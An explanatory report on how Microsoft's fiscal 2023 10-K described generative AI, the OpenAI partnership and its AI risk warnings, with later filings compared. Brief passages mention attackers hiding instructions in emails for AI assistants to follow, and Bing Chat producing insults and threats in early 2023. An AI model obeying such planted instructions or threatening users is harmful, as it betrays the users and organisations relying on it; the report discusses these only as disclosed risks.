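# Microsoft's fiscal 2023 Form 10-K on generative AI and the OpenAI partnership

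## What is a Form 10-K, and what had Microsoft agreed with OpenAI before this one?

Microsoft's Form 10-K for fiscal 2023 is its annual report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Microsoft filed it on July 27, 2023, and it covers July 1, 2022 to June 30, 2023. Midway through that fiscal year, Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, and in the following months it began putting OpenAI's models into its search engine, office software and cloud services. The filing was Microsoft's first 10-K after that announcement, and so its first full-year account of its work with generative AI (systems that produce text, images, code or other content).

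Most public companies in the United States file a 10-K every year. According to the SEC's *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, a guide for ordinary investors, the company writes the document, and its chief executive and chief financial officer certify that it is accurate and complete. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements, as well as leaving out material information if the omission would make the rest misleading. The SEC sets the topics and their order. Its staff review filings and sometimes comment on them, but the agency does not vouch for what a company writes.

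Four of the form's numbered items matter here. Item 1 describes the business, including Microsoft's AI products and, in one short paragraph, OpenAI. Item 1A lists risk factors, which are warnings about what could harm the business or its share price. In Item 7, management's discussion, executives explain the year's results, the company's cash needs and any trends they know of that could affect its finances. Item 8 contains the accounts and their notes, which take up about 40 of the document's 110 or so pages, and is the only one of the four that an outside accountant audits. How much a reader can rely on a sentence about AI therefore depends on which item it appears in. Item 1 reads much like marketing, while Item 1A can make the business look worse than it is, since companies use it to list dangers and mostly leave out what they are doing about them.

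The 10-K is a different document from the annual report to shareholders, which SEC rules require a company to send out when it holds its annual meeting. Some companies just send the 10-K, but Microsoft publishes a separate report. Its *Annual Report 2023* (2023) opens with a letter from the chief executive, Satya Nadella. He wrote it in October 2023, after Microsoft had completed its takeover of the games company Activision Blizzard, so the letter covers events that happened after the 10-K was filed in July. The letter is also bolder than the 10-K; in it, Nadella told shareholders, "This next generation of AI will reshape every software category and every business."

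Companies also file a shorter, unaudited report, the 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters. Microsoft filed two between the OpenAI announcement and July 2023, for the quarters ending in December 2022 and March 2023. According to Lexis Practice Advisor, a reference service for lawyers, a company need not repeat its risk factors in a 10-Q but must disclose material changes to them. A warning that is in the 2023 10-K but not the 2022 one may therefore have first appeared in a 10-Q.

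### Why the warnings are so long

Most of these duties depend on whether information is "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it when making a decision. No fixed sum or percentage makes a fact material, so executives and their lawyers have to use judgment and can make mistakes.

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of disclosure requirements, covers risk factors. It calls for a discussion of "the material factors that make an investment" speculative or risky, according to the text reprinted in the National Law Review. The rule had asked for the "most significant" factors before the SEC (2020) changed it in August 2020, along with requirements on business descriptions and lawsuits that had not been significantly revised in more than 30 years. Part of the aim, according to a separate National Law Review article, was to curb long and generic warnings.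 Companies whose risk factors run past 15 pages now have to add a summary. Microsoft's begin on page 23 and the next item begins on page 37, so they take up at most 15 pages.

SEC rules explain why companies list their risks, but a law Congress passed in 1995, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, better explains why the lists are so long. Suppose a company predicts that a product will sell well, it doesn't, and shareholders sue. Under the U.S. Code, the company is not liable if it labeled the prediction as forward-looking and accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements" identifying important factors that could make the results differ. It is also not liable if the prediction was immaterial, or if the shareholders cannot prove that an executive officer made or approved it knowing that it was false. When a company asks for dismissal on these grounds, the judge has to consider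 the warnings, so a well-chosen warning can end a case early.

The protection covers only statements about the future. It applies to private lawsuits under the securities laws and does not limit the SEC's own powers. It also excludes financial statements that follow standard accounting rules, so it does not cover Item 8. A note near the front of Microsoft's 10-K lists words that usually mark forward-looking statements, including "expect", "plan" and "opportunity", and refers readers to the risk factors for what might go wrong. The claim that Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, powers all of OpenAI's workloads is about the present, so adding cautionary language would not protect it.

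Courts have given lawyers another reason to be exhaustive. According to an article from the law firm Paul, Weiss, the court in the Asher case held that the two sides had to go through discovery, the slow and expensive exchange of evidence, unless the company's warnings had identified the risk that came true. The article describes the ruling as narrow and reports that fears for the safe harbor had not been borne out. Still, a cautious lawyer would respond to such a ruling by adding warnings, because an extra one takes almost no effort and leaving one out might lead to years in court.

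Microsoft (2023) issued its results press release on July 25, two days before the 10-K. The release ends with a list of 27 risks. The eleventh is "Issues about the use of artificial intelligence in our offerings", between items on the internet of things and service outages.

In one such suit, shareholders allege that Microsoft misled them with overly optimistic claims about its Copilot AI assistant and the OpenAI partnership (Okemwa, 2026, *Shareholders say Microsoft’s AI story doesn’t match reality as Azure's growth plateaus*).

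Readers should therefore be wary of relying on any single risk factor. Its inclusion shows that someone at Microsoft thought the danger was possible and worth covering, but not that they expected it. A change in wording from one year to the next is better evidence, because someone had to decide to make it.

### Three investments and two announcements

The investments began with a joint press release on July 22, 2019. Microsoft (2019) said that it would invest $1 billion, that the two companies would build new supercomputing technology on Azure, and that OpenAI would move its services there. Microsoft would also become OpenAI's "preferred partner" for bringing new AI technologies to market. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, explained the company's reasons in a post the same day (OpenAI, 2019). He wrote that OpenAI needed a lot of money for computing power to build increasingly powerful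 AI, and that building a product was the obvious way to raise it but would change the company's focus. OpenAI planned to license some of its technology instead, though it released a product, ChatGPT, three years later. Microsoft would also serve as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

Microsoft's own reasons came out much later, through documents in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, described one of them, a June 2019 memo in which Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, asked Microsoft's board to approve the $1 billion. Scott warned that Google had pulled ahead and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results. He also wanted a customer whose demands on Azure would show Microsoft what it needed to build. OpenAI had just set up a "capped-profit" company, which limits what investors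 can earn. In an email that July, GeekWire reported, Hood noted that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from Azure revenue than from any capped return on its stake. By her reasoning, much of the benefit would appear in Microsoft's accounts as cloud sales.

Microsoft next invested in OpenAI in March 2021, putting in up to $2 billion according to GeekWire, but neither company announced the deal at the time. It became public only in January 2023, when Microsoft mentioned "previous investments in 2019 and 2021" in passing. The trade publication Redmond Channel Partner put the figure at $2 billion that same day in *Microsoft Strengthens OpenAI Partnership with Further Investment* (2023). Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later investigated the partnership. The 2021 sum is blacked out in the published text of its *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI,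 Inc* (2025), but the document gives $1 billion for 2019, $10 billion for 2023 and $13 billion for all three investments, which leaves $2 billion for 2021.

Microsoft filed two 10-Ks, for fiscal 2021 and fiscal 2022, between making that investment and announcing it. The delay was probably less serious than it looks, because $2 billion was about 1 percent of Microsoft's fiscal 2022 revenue, and a reasonable investor in 2021 might well have considered it unimportant.

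The deal that matters most for the fiscal 2023 filing came on January 23, 2023. Microsoft (2023) called it the "third phase" of the partnership and described it as a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment". Microsoft would spend more on supercomputers for OpenAI's research and use OpenAI's models across its consumer and business products. Azure would remain OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and each company could sell the resulting technology independently. In a post that day, OpenAI (2023) stressed that it was still a capped-profit company controlled by a non-profit.

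Neither company gave a sum for the January 2023 investment, and DW's *Microsoft makes major investment in ChatGPT-creator OpenAI* (2023) noted that Microsoft had not disclosed one. The figure of $10 billion came from earlier press reports of talks between the two, which MSPoweruser's *Microsoft confirms third phase of "multibillion dollar investment" in OpenAI* compared with the vaguer official wording. The CMA confirms the $10 billion figure for January 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), a report on Nadella's testimony in the Musk case, puts the total through early 2023 at about $13 billion. The $92 billion in its title comes from Microsoft's planning documents of that time. Microsoft's word "multiyear" suggests a commitment to pay the $10 billion over time rather than all in January.

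Negotiations over the deal began in the summer of 2022, GeekWire found, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, so the timing doesn't suggest a reaction to the release. During 2022, OpenAI's staff were already trying to reach $100 million in revenue, a target that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told them they needed to hit to justify Microsoft's next investment.

The contracts included terms that the announcements left out. According to the CMA, the 2023 agreement on joint development and sales runs for about eight years, into 2030. Each company pays the other a share of revenue from the commercial use of OpenAI's technology. Microsoft has an exclusive license to OpenAI's intellectual property, apart from the rights OpenAI keeps and certain exceptions, including anything that counts as artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system with expert-level ability across more fields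 than any one person could master). OpenAI must buy dedicated supercomputers from Microsoft. Any return on the investment above a set multiple goes to OpenAI's non-profit parent.

The 2019 and 2021 agreements gave Microsoft the right to appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's non-profit. Microsoft never used that right, and the 2023 agreements dropped it. Microsoft therefore had less formal say over the board after its largest investment in OpenAI than after its first billion dollars.

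Under the 2019 terms, only Microsoft could commercialize what came out of the partnership, but the 2021 terms let OpenAI do so too. By the time of the 10-K, Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and its cloud supplier, and was also competing with OpenAI by selling products built on its models. The two blog posts of January 2023 mentioned the cloud exclusivity but not that the companies shared revenue.

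### The year that the filing covers

In January 2023, Microsoft gave businesses broad access to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which they pay to use OpenAI's models. In February it launched a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot, Bing Chat. That spring it announced several assistants under the name Copilot, for Microsoft 365 (the package that includes Word and Excel), for Windows and for security teams. GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code, was already on sale.

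In his October letter, Nadella wrote that Microsoft 365 Copilot, which had already been announced, would become generally available to business customers "later this year". The fiscal year had ended on June 30, so the fiscal 2023 accounts can include almost no revenue from it.

In fiscal 2023 Microsoft's revenue rose 7 percent to $211.9 billion, and its operating income rose 6 percent to $88.5 billion. Net income fell about 1 percent to $72.4 billion, for reasons that had little to do with AI. The year before had included a one-time tax benefit of $3.3 billion, and in fiscal 2023 Microsoft took a $1.2 billion charge, mostly for layoffs. Without those items, net income rose 6 percent. Microsoft could have afforded to pay $10 billion all at once, since that was about 14 percent of the year's net income.

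In the last quarter of the fiscal year, revenue from Azure and other cloud services rose 26 percent, while revenue from devices fell 20 percent and sales of Windows to PC makers fell 12 percent. Revenue from search and news advertising, the business that Bing Chat was meant to help, grew 8 percent after subtracting payments to partners. In the release, Nadella spoke of "leading the new AI platform shift", but it gave no figure for revenue from AI.

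## How did the filing describe generative AI and the OpenAI partnership?

### From the metaverse to generative AI

Microsoft's *Annual Report* on Form 10-K for fiscal 2022 opens with small businesses, hybrid work and the cloud. The introduction mentions AI in only one sentence, in its fourth and last paragraph. That paragraph then turns to "metaverse experiences", meaning virtual worlds where customers could simulate a factory or feel more present at work while at home.

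Microsoft's fiscal 2023 Form 10-K introduced AI in the first paragraph, as the technology behind the company's platforms and tools, and devoted most of the second to it. Microsoft said it was "infusing generative AI capability into our consumer and commercial offerings" and aimed to add a copilot to every service in the Microsoft Cloud. The filing dropped the previous year's sentence about the metaverse but kept a short passage on mixed reality further on. It also changed how it described the environment Microsoft helped customers create, from "a secure hybrid work environment" in 2022 to a "secure, productive" one in 2023.

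The change was partly one of emphasis, since Microsoft was already selling AI in 2022. Both filings contain the sentence "The ability to convert data into AI drives our competitive advantage." In 2022, Microsoft followed that sentence with a description of tools that programmers could use to build their own machine-learning models. In 2023, it instead described a new data platform and then GitHub Copilot, a finished product. Most of the new AI products in the 2023 filing are also ones that people can use without building anything.

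In Item 1, Microsoft described what it wanted to do with generative AI but gave investors very little information about its progress. Some of these products were not yet on general sale, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, though Microsoft wrote in the present tense that Copilot "combines next-generation AI with business data". Microsoft reported that LinkedIn had over 950 million members and that its games subscription offered over 400 titles, but it gave no user numbers for Bing Chat or any of the copilots.

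The introduction ends with a promise to develop AI responsibly and lists six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The 2022 introduction has no such list. Microsoft did not explain there who applies the principles or what happens when a product falls short of one, so an investor can learn little from the list except that Microsoft wanted it near the front. The next year, in the introduction to its *Form 10-K* (2024), Microsoft replaced the list with a general commitment to build AI responsibly, "with safety and security from the outset", and it has kept similar wording since.

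### Four sentences about OpenAI

Item 1 has one four-sentence, 54-word paragraph on OpenAI, in a passage about Azure. Three of the sentences closely follow the January 2023 announcement, but in the filing Microsoft presented its promises as things it was already doing.

The paragraph begins by describing a "long-term partnership" with OpenAI. "Long-term" is fair, since the companies had worked together for four years and their main commercial agreement runs into 2030. "Partnership" is less informative, because Microsoft did not mention in the paragraph that it had invested in OpenAI. The only "investments" it described there were in supercomputers. A reader who knew nothing else about the two companies might think OpenAI was a supplier that also rented some servers.

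Microsoft wrote that it deploys OpenAI's models "across our consumer and enterprise products". This was true, but the filing does not make clear how much it covers. Elsewhere in Item 1, Microsoft described Bing Chat, Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot without indicating whose models they ran on. A later passage on Azure mentioned "GPT-4 services" for developers, but did not say that GPT-4 is an OpenAI model. An investor therefore could not tell from Item 1 which products would be disrupted if OpenAI's models became unavailable.

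The sentence about the cloud makes the strongest claim of the four: "As OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, Azure powers all of OpenAI's workloads." It is also the easiest to check, because a single OpenAI workload on another company's cloud would make it false. The exclusivity bound only OpenAI, so Microsoft was free to work with other developers. In the same filing, Microsoft listed Meta's LLaMA2 model among rival products whose makers were often "current or potential partners".

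Microsoft evidently meant the sentence to advertise Azure, but it also raises a question about revenue, because OpenAI was a large Azure customer that Microsoft was funding. Item 1 contains no figure for what OpenAI paid, so a reader could not tell how much of Azure's growth came from a company that was spending Microsoft's money.

Finally, Microsoft reported that it had "increased" its investments in specialized supercomputers to speed up OpenAI's research. The sentence gives no amount or baseline, so even a small increase would make it true.

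### The "third phase" sentence

Microsoft mentions OpenAI again in Item 1A, in the risk factor on acquisitions, joint ventures and strategic alliances (a separate risk factor on AI also names it). Its examples of such deals include its purchases of the games company ZeniMax Media for $8.1 billion and the speech-recognition software maker Nuance for $18.8 billion, and its agreement to buy Activision Blizzard for $68.7 billion. Microsoft then adds a new sentence: "In January 2023 we announced the third phase of our OpenAI strategic partnership."

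The OpenAI partnership is the only one of the four deals without a price, although at $10 billion it was larger than the ZeniMax purchase. Microsoft may have left the price out simply because it had announced prices for the three acquisitions but never for OpenAI. But the omission makes the risk factor less useful, because readers need to know how much Microsoft had invested to judge the importance of its warning that it might get "an unsatisfactory return on our investment".

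The warnings around the sentence fit OpenAI surprisingly well. Besides poor returns, Microsoft warned of new compliance obligations and distracted managers. It added that an arrangement that failed to anticipate the parties' changing circumstances and interests might lead to "early termination or renegotiation". Microsoft and OpenAI have since renegotiated more than once, so this warning may look like a hint that Microsoft expected trouble.

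All of these warnings were already in the 2022 filing, where Microsoft applied them only to the three acquisitions. When it added OpenAI to the examples, the only change it made to the warnings was to replace "These acquisitions" with "Acquisitions", presumably because the new example was not an acquisition. The addition shows that by July 2023 Microsoft thought the partnership important enough to list beside its largest takeovers.

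Microsoft had already invested in OpenAI twice by July 2022, but its fiscal 2022 Form 10-K does not mention OpenAI in the introduction, the main passage on the cloud, or the risk factor on acquisitions.

Microsoft added the "third phase" sentence at some point in the six months before the 10-K came out. The risk factor on acquisitions in Microsoft's *Form 10-Q* (2023) for the quarter ending in December 2022 lists the same three deals and gives the same warnings, but doesn't mention OpenAI. Microsoft filed this 10-Q after announcing the investment, but the share count on the cover is from January 19, four days before the announcement, so Microsoft's lawyers may have finished most of the text by then. The balance sheet in Microsoft's *Form 10-Q* (2023) for the March quarter doesn't name OpenAI either, since it combines all of Microsoft's equity investments in one line.

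### The terms that Microsoft left out

Neither passage contains any of the deal's financial or legal terms. An investor would have wanted to know at least how much Microsoft was investing, what share of OpenAI's profits it would get, how the companies divided revenue, what rights Microsoft had to OpenAI's technology, and what could end those rights. The answers came out over the next three years, most of them from sources other than Microsoft's 10-Ks.

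By the middle of 2023, OpenAI had disclosed the most unusual term on its website's corporate structure page, which said that Microsoft's license excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved it. In a January 2025 blog post, Microsoft confirmed the revenue sharing and its right to use OpenAI's technology in products such as Copilot. That same month, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, including this one. They found that the cloud companies had rights to a share of revenue and that the developers had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud.

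The CMA's 2025 decision revealed the size of the investment and the cap on Microsoft's returns, and the Musk case revealed the return Microsoft had hoped for.

Much of this secrecy was ordinary. Companies seldom publish what they pay their suppliers, and the CMA itself redacted commercially sensitive figures. Revenue from generative AI was also tiny compared with Microsoft's total revenue that year, so how it was split probably made little difference to the value of a Microsoft share in July 2023.

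The omission of the AGI exception is harder to excuse. The exception let OpenAI's board cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most advanced models by deciding that they amounted to AGI, and Microsoft had just told its shareholders that it was putting generative AI into everything it sold. A sentence on the exception would have been more useful to them than the general warning about renegotiation. Item 1A is meant to warn shareholders about things that may never happen, so the exception was relevant even though Microsoft could reasonably say that few people in 2023 expected AGI soon. Microsoft could also reasonably say that OpenAI had already published the exception, but most shareholders do not read OpenAI's website.

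### Was Microsoft dependent on OpenAI?

In the part of Item 1 on research and intellectual property, Microsoft said it believed that its research and product development were "not materially dependent on any single license or other agreement with a third party". This seems to conflict with its enthusiasm for OpenAI elsewhere in the filing.

The same sentence appears in the 2022 filing, so Microsoft did not write it with the 2023 deal in mind. It also remained in the 10-Ks for fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, despite every later change to the partnership. The only edit across the five filings is a stray hyphen added to "third party" in 2025. The sentence is therefore poor evidence of what Microsoft's executives thought about OpenAI in July 2023, and at most shows that somebody reviewed it and decided to keep it.

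The filing said Microsoft believed that its research and product development did not depend materially on any single agreement with a third party. This was probably accurate for the company as a whole, because almost all of its fiscal 2023 revenue came from products that would have carried on without OpenAI, such as Windows, Office and most of Azure. The statement is also narrow. It is worded as an opinion, it covers the development of products but not their sale, and it refers to "any single" agreement, whereas Microsoft had several with OpenAI.

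The statement would have been very hard to defend for generative AI alone. Microsoft had built its search chatbot and its main copilots on OpenAI's models, and it had no model of its own that could obviously replace them. Losing access to those models would have set back the products it had moved to the front of the 10-K. A careful investor in 2023 would have concluded that the growth Microsoft was promising from AI depended on OpenAI, although its existing business did not.

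Microsoft has since added more alternatives. In fiscal 2024 it reported that it offered customers a range of leading models, including some from partners, and that one of its engineering groups was developing its own advanced models. These changes make the earlier sentence easier to believe.

Yet in Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), the sentence appears a few pages before a new warning that the company's AI strategy "depends in part on strategic relationships with third parties" that supply models and other technology. Both can be true, since a company may need several partners without needing any particular one, but the warning is better evidence of what Microsoft worries about.

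### From exclusive customer to named competitor

The 2023 filing describes OpenAI only as a partner. Microsoft named Amazon, Google and Meta among its competitors in AI, and Google and Meta in search advertising. It left out OpenAI, even though ChatGPT was an obvious rival to Bing Chat and both companies were selling access to OpenAI's models. The next three 10-Ks treat OpenAI differently:

| 10-K | Exclusivity claim in Item 1 | OpenAI as a competitor in Item 1 | OpenAI in the acquisitions risk factor |
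|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | Yes | Not listed | "Third phase" sentence |
| Fiscal 2024 | Yes, word for word | Listed for AI and for search advertising | "Third phase" sentence |
| Fiscal 2025 | Removed | No competitors named | "Third phase" sentence |
| Fiscal 2026 | Absent | No competitors named | "Long-term strategic partnership" |

In the 2024 filing, Microsoft listed OpenAI, along with Anthropic and Meta, as an emerging competitor in AI, and noted that many of these companies were also current or potential partners. It named OpenAI immediately after Google among its competitors in search advertising. It also repeated the 2023 paragraph on OpenAI verbatim, so the filing describes OpenAI as both a competitor and a customer that ran everything on Azure. OpenAI had been both for some time, and Microsoft could have listed it as a competitor a year earlier.

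In 2024, Microsoft also added a sentence to its risk factor on acquisitions, warning that it had "limited ability to control or influence third parties with whom we have arrangements". In November 2023, OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman with almost no notice to Microsoft and reinstated him within days. Microsoft did not connect the sentence to that episode or to any partner, but the episode is the most likely reason for the change.

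Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2025) omits the OpenAI paragraph, including the claim of exclusivity. Microsoft could not have repeated that claim, because it had given up exclusivity that January. Under the new terms, OpenAI could get additional computing capacity elsewhere as long as Microsoft had the first chance to supply it, known as a right of first refusal. Item 1 does not mention this change, so a shareholder who read only that part of the 10-K would have had to compare two years' filings to notice the omission.

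The deletion shouldn't be given much weight, though, because Microsoft shortened the whole business description that year. It cut the passages on Windows 11 and GitHub Copilot from the same part of Item 1. It also removed the names of all its competitors, including Apple and Google, so OpenAI's absence from the list doesn't mean that Microsoft had stopped seeing it as a rival.

The companies renegotiated again in October 2025. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal in return for extending its rights to OpenAI's models and products to 2032, including models developed after AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI, so the board could no longer decide this alone. This addressed the largest risk that the 2023 filing had left out.

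The most recent 10-K, from July 2026, is the best guide to where the relationship stands in late 2026. Microsoft dropped the "third phase" sentence, by then three and a half years old, and wrote that it has "a long-term strategic partnership with OpenAI". In a separate risk factor, it described partners that supply it with models, compete with it and are in some cases "significant customers of Azure". It named none of them, but OpenAI fits all three descriptions. Microsoft warned that these partners might move their workloads and that the Azure business it expected from them "may not be realized or sustained". In 2023 it had presented OpenAI's use of Azure only as a strength.

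## How did the warnings about responsible AI, reputation and regulation change?

### A warning from 2018

In August 2018, almost a year before it first invested in OpenAI, Microsoft filed a 10-K for fiscal 2018 with a risk factor that warned of problems in "the use of artificial intelligence in our offerings". According to CRN's *Microsoft Warns That Artificial Intelligence, Trade Policies May Present Risks To Business*, the company had never before mentioned AI in such detail in a 10-K's risk factors.

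The 2018 version ran to about 150 words and mostly concerned AI that classifies and predicts. Microsoft warned that algorithms might be flawed and datasets too small or biased, which could undermine the software's "decisions, predictions, or analysis". It also warned that "inappropriate or controversial data practices", by Microsoft or others, could make people less willing to accept AI. Data was an obvious worry that summer because the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), had taken effect in May. Microsoft wrote nothing about AI producing offensive content, although in 2016 it had withdrawn its chatbot Tay within a day for posting racist messages.

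Microsoft also repeated the warning in a quarterly report, which Business Insider covered in *Microsoft warns investors that its artificial intelligence tech could go awry*. Someone who read only that report could easily have thought the warning was new.

By the fiscal 2022 10-K, Microsoft had expanded the risk factor to about 210 words. The company now warned about poor "AI development or deployment practices" in general, said these might "cause harm to individuals or society", and added regulatory action to the possible consequences. The 2022 text already covered many of the concerns people associate with the period after ChatGPT, including bias, ethical problems, effects on employment and new European laws.

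### The 2023 rewrite

In fiscal 2023 Microsoft added almost 100 words to the risk factor, nearly twice as many as it had added in the previous four years combined. It kept only three of the ten sentences from 2022 word for word, and those were the least substantive: Microsoft expects its AI business to grow, it hopes AI will make customers more productive, and AI, like many innovations, comes with risks.

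| Subject | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in the heading | "reputational harm or liability" | "reputational or competitive harm or liability" |
| Who develops the AI | "first- and third-party AI" | Microsoft or others, "including our strategic partner, OpenAI" |
| Possible flaws | Algorithms | Algorithms or training methods |
| Datasets | Insufficient or biased | Overbroad, insufficient or biased |
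| Generated content | Not mentioned | May be "offensive, illegal, or otherwise harmful" |
| Human review of outputs | Not mentioned | "may be required" for some |
| Customers' behavior | Not mentioned | "unintended usage or customization" |
| Sources of legal liability | Includes proposed AI legislation, as in the EU | Adds new applications of existing privacy, intellectual property and other laws |

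The change to the heading matters least, because Microsoft had listed "competitive harm" in the body of the warning since 2018.

In 2022 Microsoft warned that a dataset might contain too little or be biased. In 2023 it added that a dataset might be "overbroad", meaning that it contains things it shouldn't. The models behind ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot had learned from enormous quantities of text and code that other people wrote. Microsoft did not explicitly connect the new word to that training, but it added the clause on existing privacy and intellectual property law in the same year. Together, the two additions suggest that its lawyers were wondering whether courts would accept this kind of training.

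Microsoft did not warn in its fiscal 2023 10-K that generated content might be wrong, even though the best-known fault of chatbots by July 2023 was that they state false things fluently. The closest it came was to say that its products might not work as intended and that people might have to review some outputs. For software that drafts documents and summarizes meetings, mistakes were arguably a bigger commercial danger than offensive remarks. By its fiscal 2025 10-K, Microsoft had added "inaccurate" to its descriptions of both datasets and generated content.

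The sentence on human review also matters commercially. Microsoft was selling its copilots as a way to save time, and they save less when somebody has to check their answers. The filing does not make clear which outputs need checking, or whether Microsoft or the customer would check them.

Two of the other additions concern outside developers, of which the risk factor names only OpenAI, and businesses that use the models. By then, businesses were building their own products on OpenAI's models through Azure, and they might use or adapt the models in ways Microsoft had not planned for. A fault in OpenAI's model could therefore surface in a customer's product, and Microsoft might still be blamed. The warning concerns what OpenAI's technology might do and does not cover the possibility that Microsoft might lose access to it.

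Most of these changes are hard to date more precisely than to the year between the two 10-Ks. Microsoft also printed its full risk factors in its 10-Qs for the December 2022 and March 2023 quarters, and some of the new wording may have appeared there first.

### Security, abuse and lawsuits

Microsoft also added AI to risk factors on other subjects, often in only a few words. The longest additions are about security. In one, Microsoft warns that growing use of generative AI in its own offices "may create new attack methods for adversaries". For instance, an attacker might hide instructions in an email, hoping that an AI assistant will read and follow them.

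The other warning concerns the products. Microsoft wrote that it was "actively adding new generative AI features to our services", and that these might face "unanticipated security threats" because generative AI was a new field and understanding of how to protect it "continues to develop". This is perhaps the most useful new warning in the filing, because Microsoft sells security software and was telling investors that nobody yet fully knew how to secure something it planned to put into every service in its cloud. Microsoft did not say this in Item 1, where it presented the speed of the rollout purely as an advantage.

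In the risk factor on abuse of its platforms, Microsoft noted that people might impersonate others "through the use of AI technologies". In 2022 it had warned that people might use its services to "disseminate" harmful or illegal content, and in 2023 it changed this to "generate or disseminate". Generating content involves a different kind of responsibility. American law largely protects companies from liability for what their users post, but it is much less clear that the protection extends to what a company's own software writes.

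Microsoft made two smaller additions about the market for AI. In a new item on competition, it wrote that to compete in AI it would have to respond to "potential regulatory developments, and public scrutiny". It also added Bing Chat to a list of features that might not attract enough use.

In 2022, Windows was the only product Microsoft named when it warned that product releases might lead to lawsuits. The fiscal 2023 filing added "AI services". A group of programmers had already sued Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and OpenAI over GitHub Copilot in November 2022, alleging that it reproduced their open-source code without the credit that the licenses require.

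Yet the risk factor on infringing other people's intellectual property does not mention AI. It is also weaker than the 2022 version, in which Microsoft said that infringement claims might increase because of "constant technological change", among other reasons. Microsoft cut that warning in the same year that generative AI made it more plausible. The most likely explanation is that Microsoft was shortening the whole group of intellectual property warnings, and whoever did so may not have been thinking about AI. The clause in the AI risk factor partly makes up for the cut, but a shareholder who read only the pages on intellectual property would have missed it.

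### Responsible AI and reputation

Item 1A also has a general risk factor on Microsoft's reputation, which lists three kinds of things that might damage it: new products or terms that people dislike; public scrutiny of decisions about privacy, data or content; and a group of failures that includes security breaches and the actions of partners or employees. The list is identical in the 10-Ks for fiscal 2018, 2022 and 2023, and it doesn't mention AI.

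In 2023 Microsoft treated responsible AI as a promise and a selling point. The 10-K listed the company's six principles near the front of Item 1 and offered Azure customers "responsible AI protections". The risk factors in Item 1A do not use the phrase "responsible AI". An investor might have expected the two sections to match, since a company that advertises its principles has more to lose when it breaks them.

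The AI risk factor warns at length about damage to Microsoft's reputation, including over human rights, privacy and jobs. The 2023 text attributes trouble to flawed technology, to "ineffective or inadequate" practices by Microsoft or others, and to customers. It does not mention that Microsoft had set its own rules or that it might fail to follow them.

In the fiscal 2026 10-K, Microsoft added "responsible AI failures" to the list, beside cybersecurity incidents, and extended the entry on public scrutiny to the "development and deployment of AI". It also expects the companies it acquires to meet its responsible AI policies, whereas in 2023 it mentioned only data governance, privacy and cybersecurity.

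### From possible laws to the AI Act

Microsoft's warnings on regulation changed steadily, from describing AI regulation as possible to describing it as under way. In 2018 the company wrote that legislative or regulatory action "could also emerge in the area of AI", and by 2022 it wrote that such action "is emerging". The 2022 AI risk factor also referred to "new proposed legislation regulating AI" in places such as the EU, where the European Commission had published a draft in April 2021.

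Microsoft had warned shareholders about European AI law before, but its 2023 filing was more specific. The company named the AI Act, which it said "is being considered", and warned that the law might bring "increased costs or decreased opportunities" for its AI services in Europe.

Microsoft did not state how large the fines could be. The European Commission's draft AI Act allowed fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue for the most serious violations, which for Microsoft in fiscal 2023 would have been about $12.7 billion. A fine near that size was very unlikely, but an investor would still want to know the limit. Microsoft had given the equivalent figure for the GDPR, 4 percent, in its 2022 filing, but in 2023 it replaced that figure with "significant monetary penalties".

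Existing laws were the more immediate danger, because the GDPR was already in force while the AI Act was still a bill. Microsoft's changes reflect this. Besides the clause on "new applications" of existing laws, it added AI services to a passage about how much its services depend on what it learns from data. Microsoft warned that regulators might restrict its use of that data, which they could do without a new law, and that it might then not earn the return it expected.

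### How much do such warnings tell a reader?

The warnings arguably tell a reader very little. Microsoft gave no probabilities, dollar amounts or examples in the AI risk factor. Almost any company selling a chatbot in 2023 could have used the same text with the names of Microsoft and OpenAI removed. Microsoft also had the legal reasons already described to list every danger it could think of.

The warnings also tend to follow events. In February 2023, soon after its launch, Bing Chat produced insults and threats in some long conversations, and Microsoft responded by limiting their length. Five months later, Microsoft told investors that content generated by AI "may be offensive", which shareholders who followed the news already knew. The warning about AI services likewise came after the lawsuit over GitHub Copilot.

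Even so, the 2023 changes seem to be more than habit. Microsoft revised the AI risk factor almost sentence by sentence but left the list of threats to its reputation unchanged. The additions are also fairly specific to generative AI. They cover training methods, generated content and customers who adapt a model, whereas mere padding might have added more about bias or ethics. The changes are decent evidence of which problems Microsoft's lawyers had come to take seriously by July 2023, but much weaker evidence of how likely those problems were.

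Several of the warnings have since come true. In the 2026 filing, Microsoft wrote that it had "experienced", and expected to keep experiencing, cases in which its AI had unintended consequences or customers used it in unforeseen ways. It had introduced both risks in 2023, but only as possibilities. In the 2026 risk factor on intellectual property, it also disclosed "current copyright infringement and other claims arising from AI training" and from the use of AI. The AI Act has become law. These developments didn't take much foresight to predict in 2023, but the new phrases were a reasonably good guide to them for investors.

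The security warnings have a more mixed record. Microsoft now states as fact that attackers use AI to work faster and on a larger scale, which is a somewhat different danger from the ones it added in 2023. It still says only that its own use of AI "may create new attack surfaces". The breach it describes in most detail began in November 2023, when attackers used a much older method, trying common passwords until they got into a disused test account.

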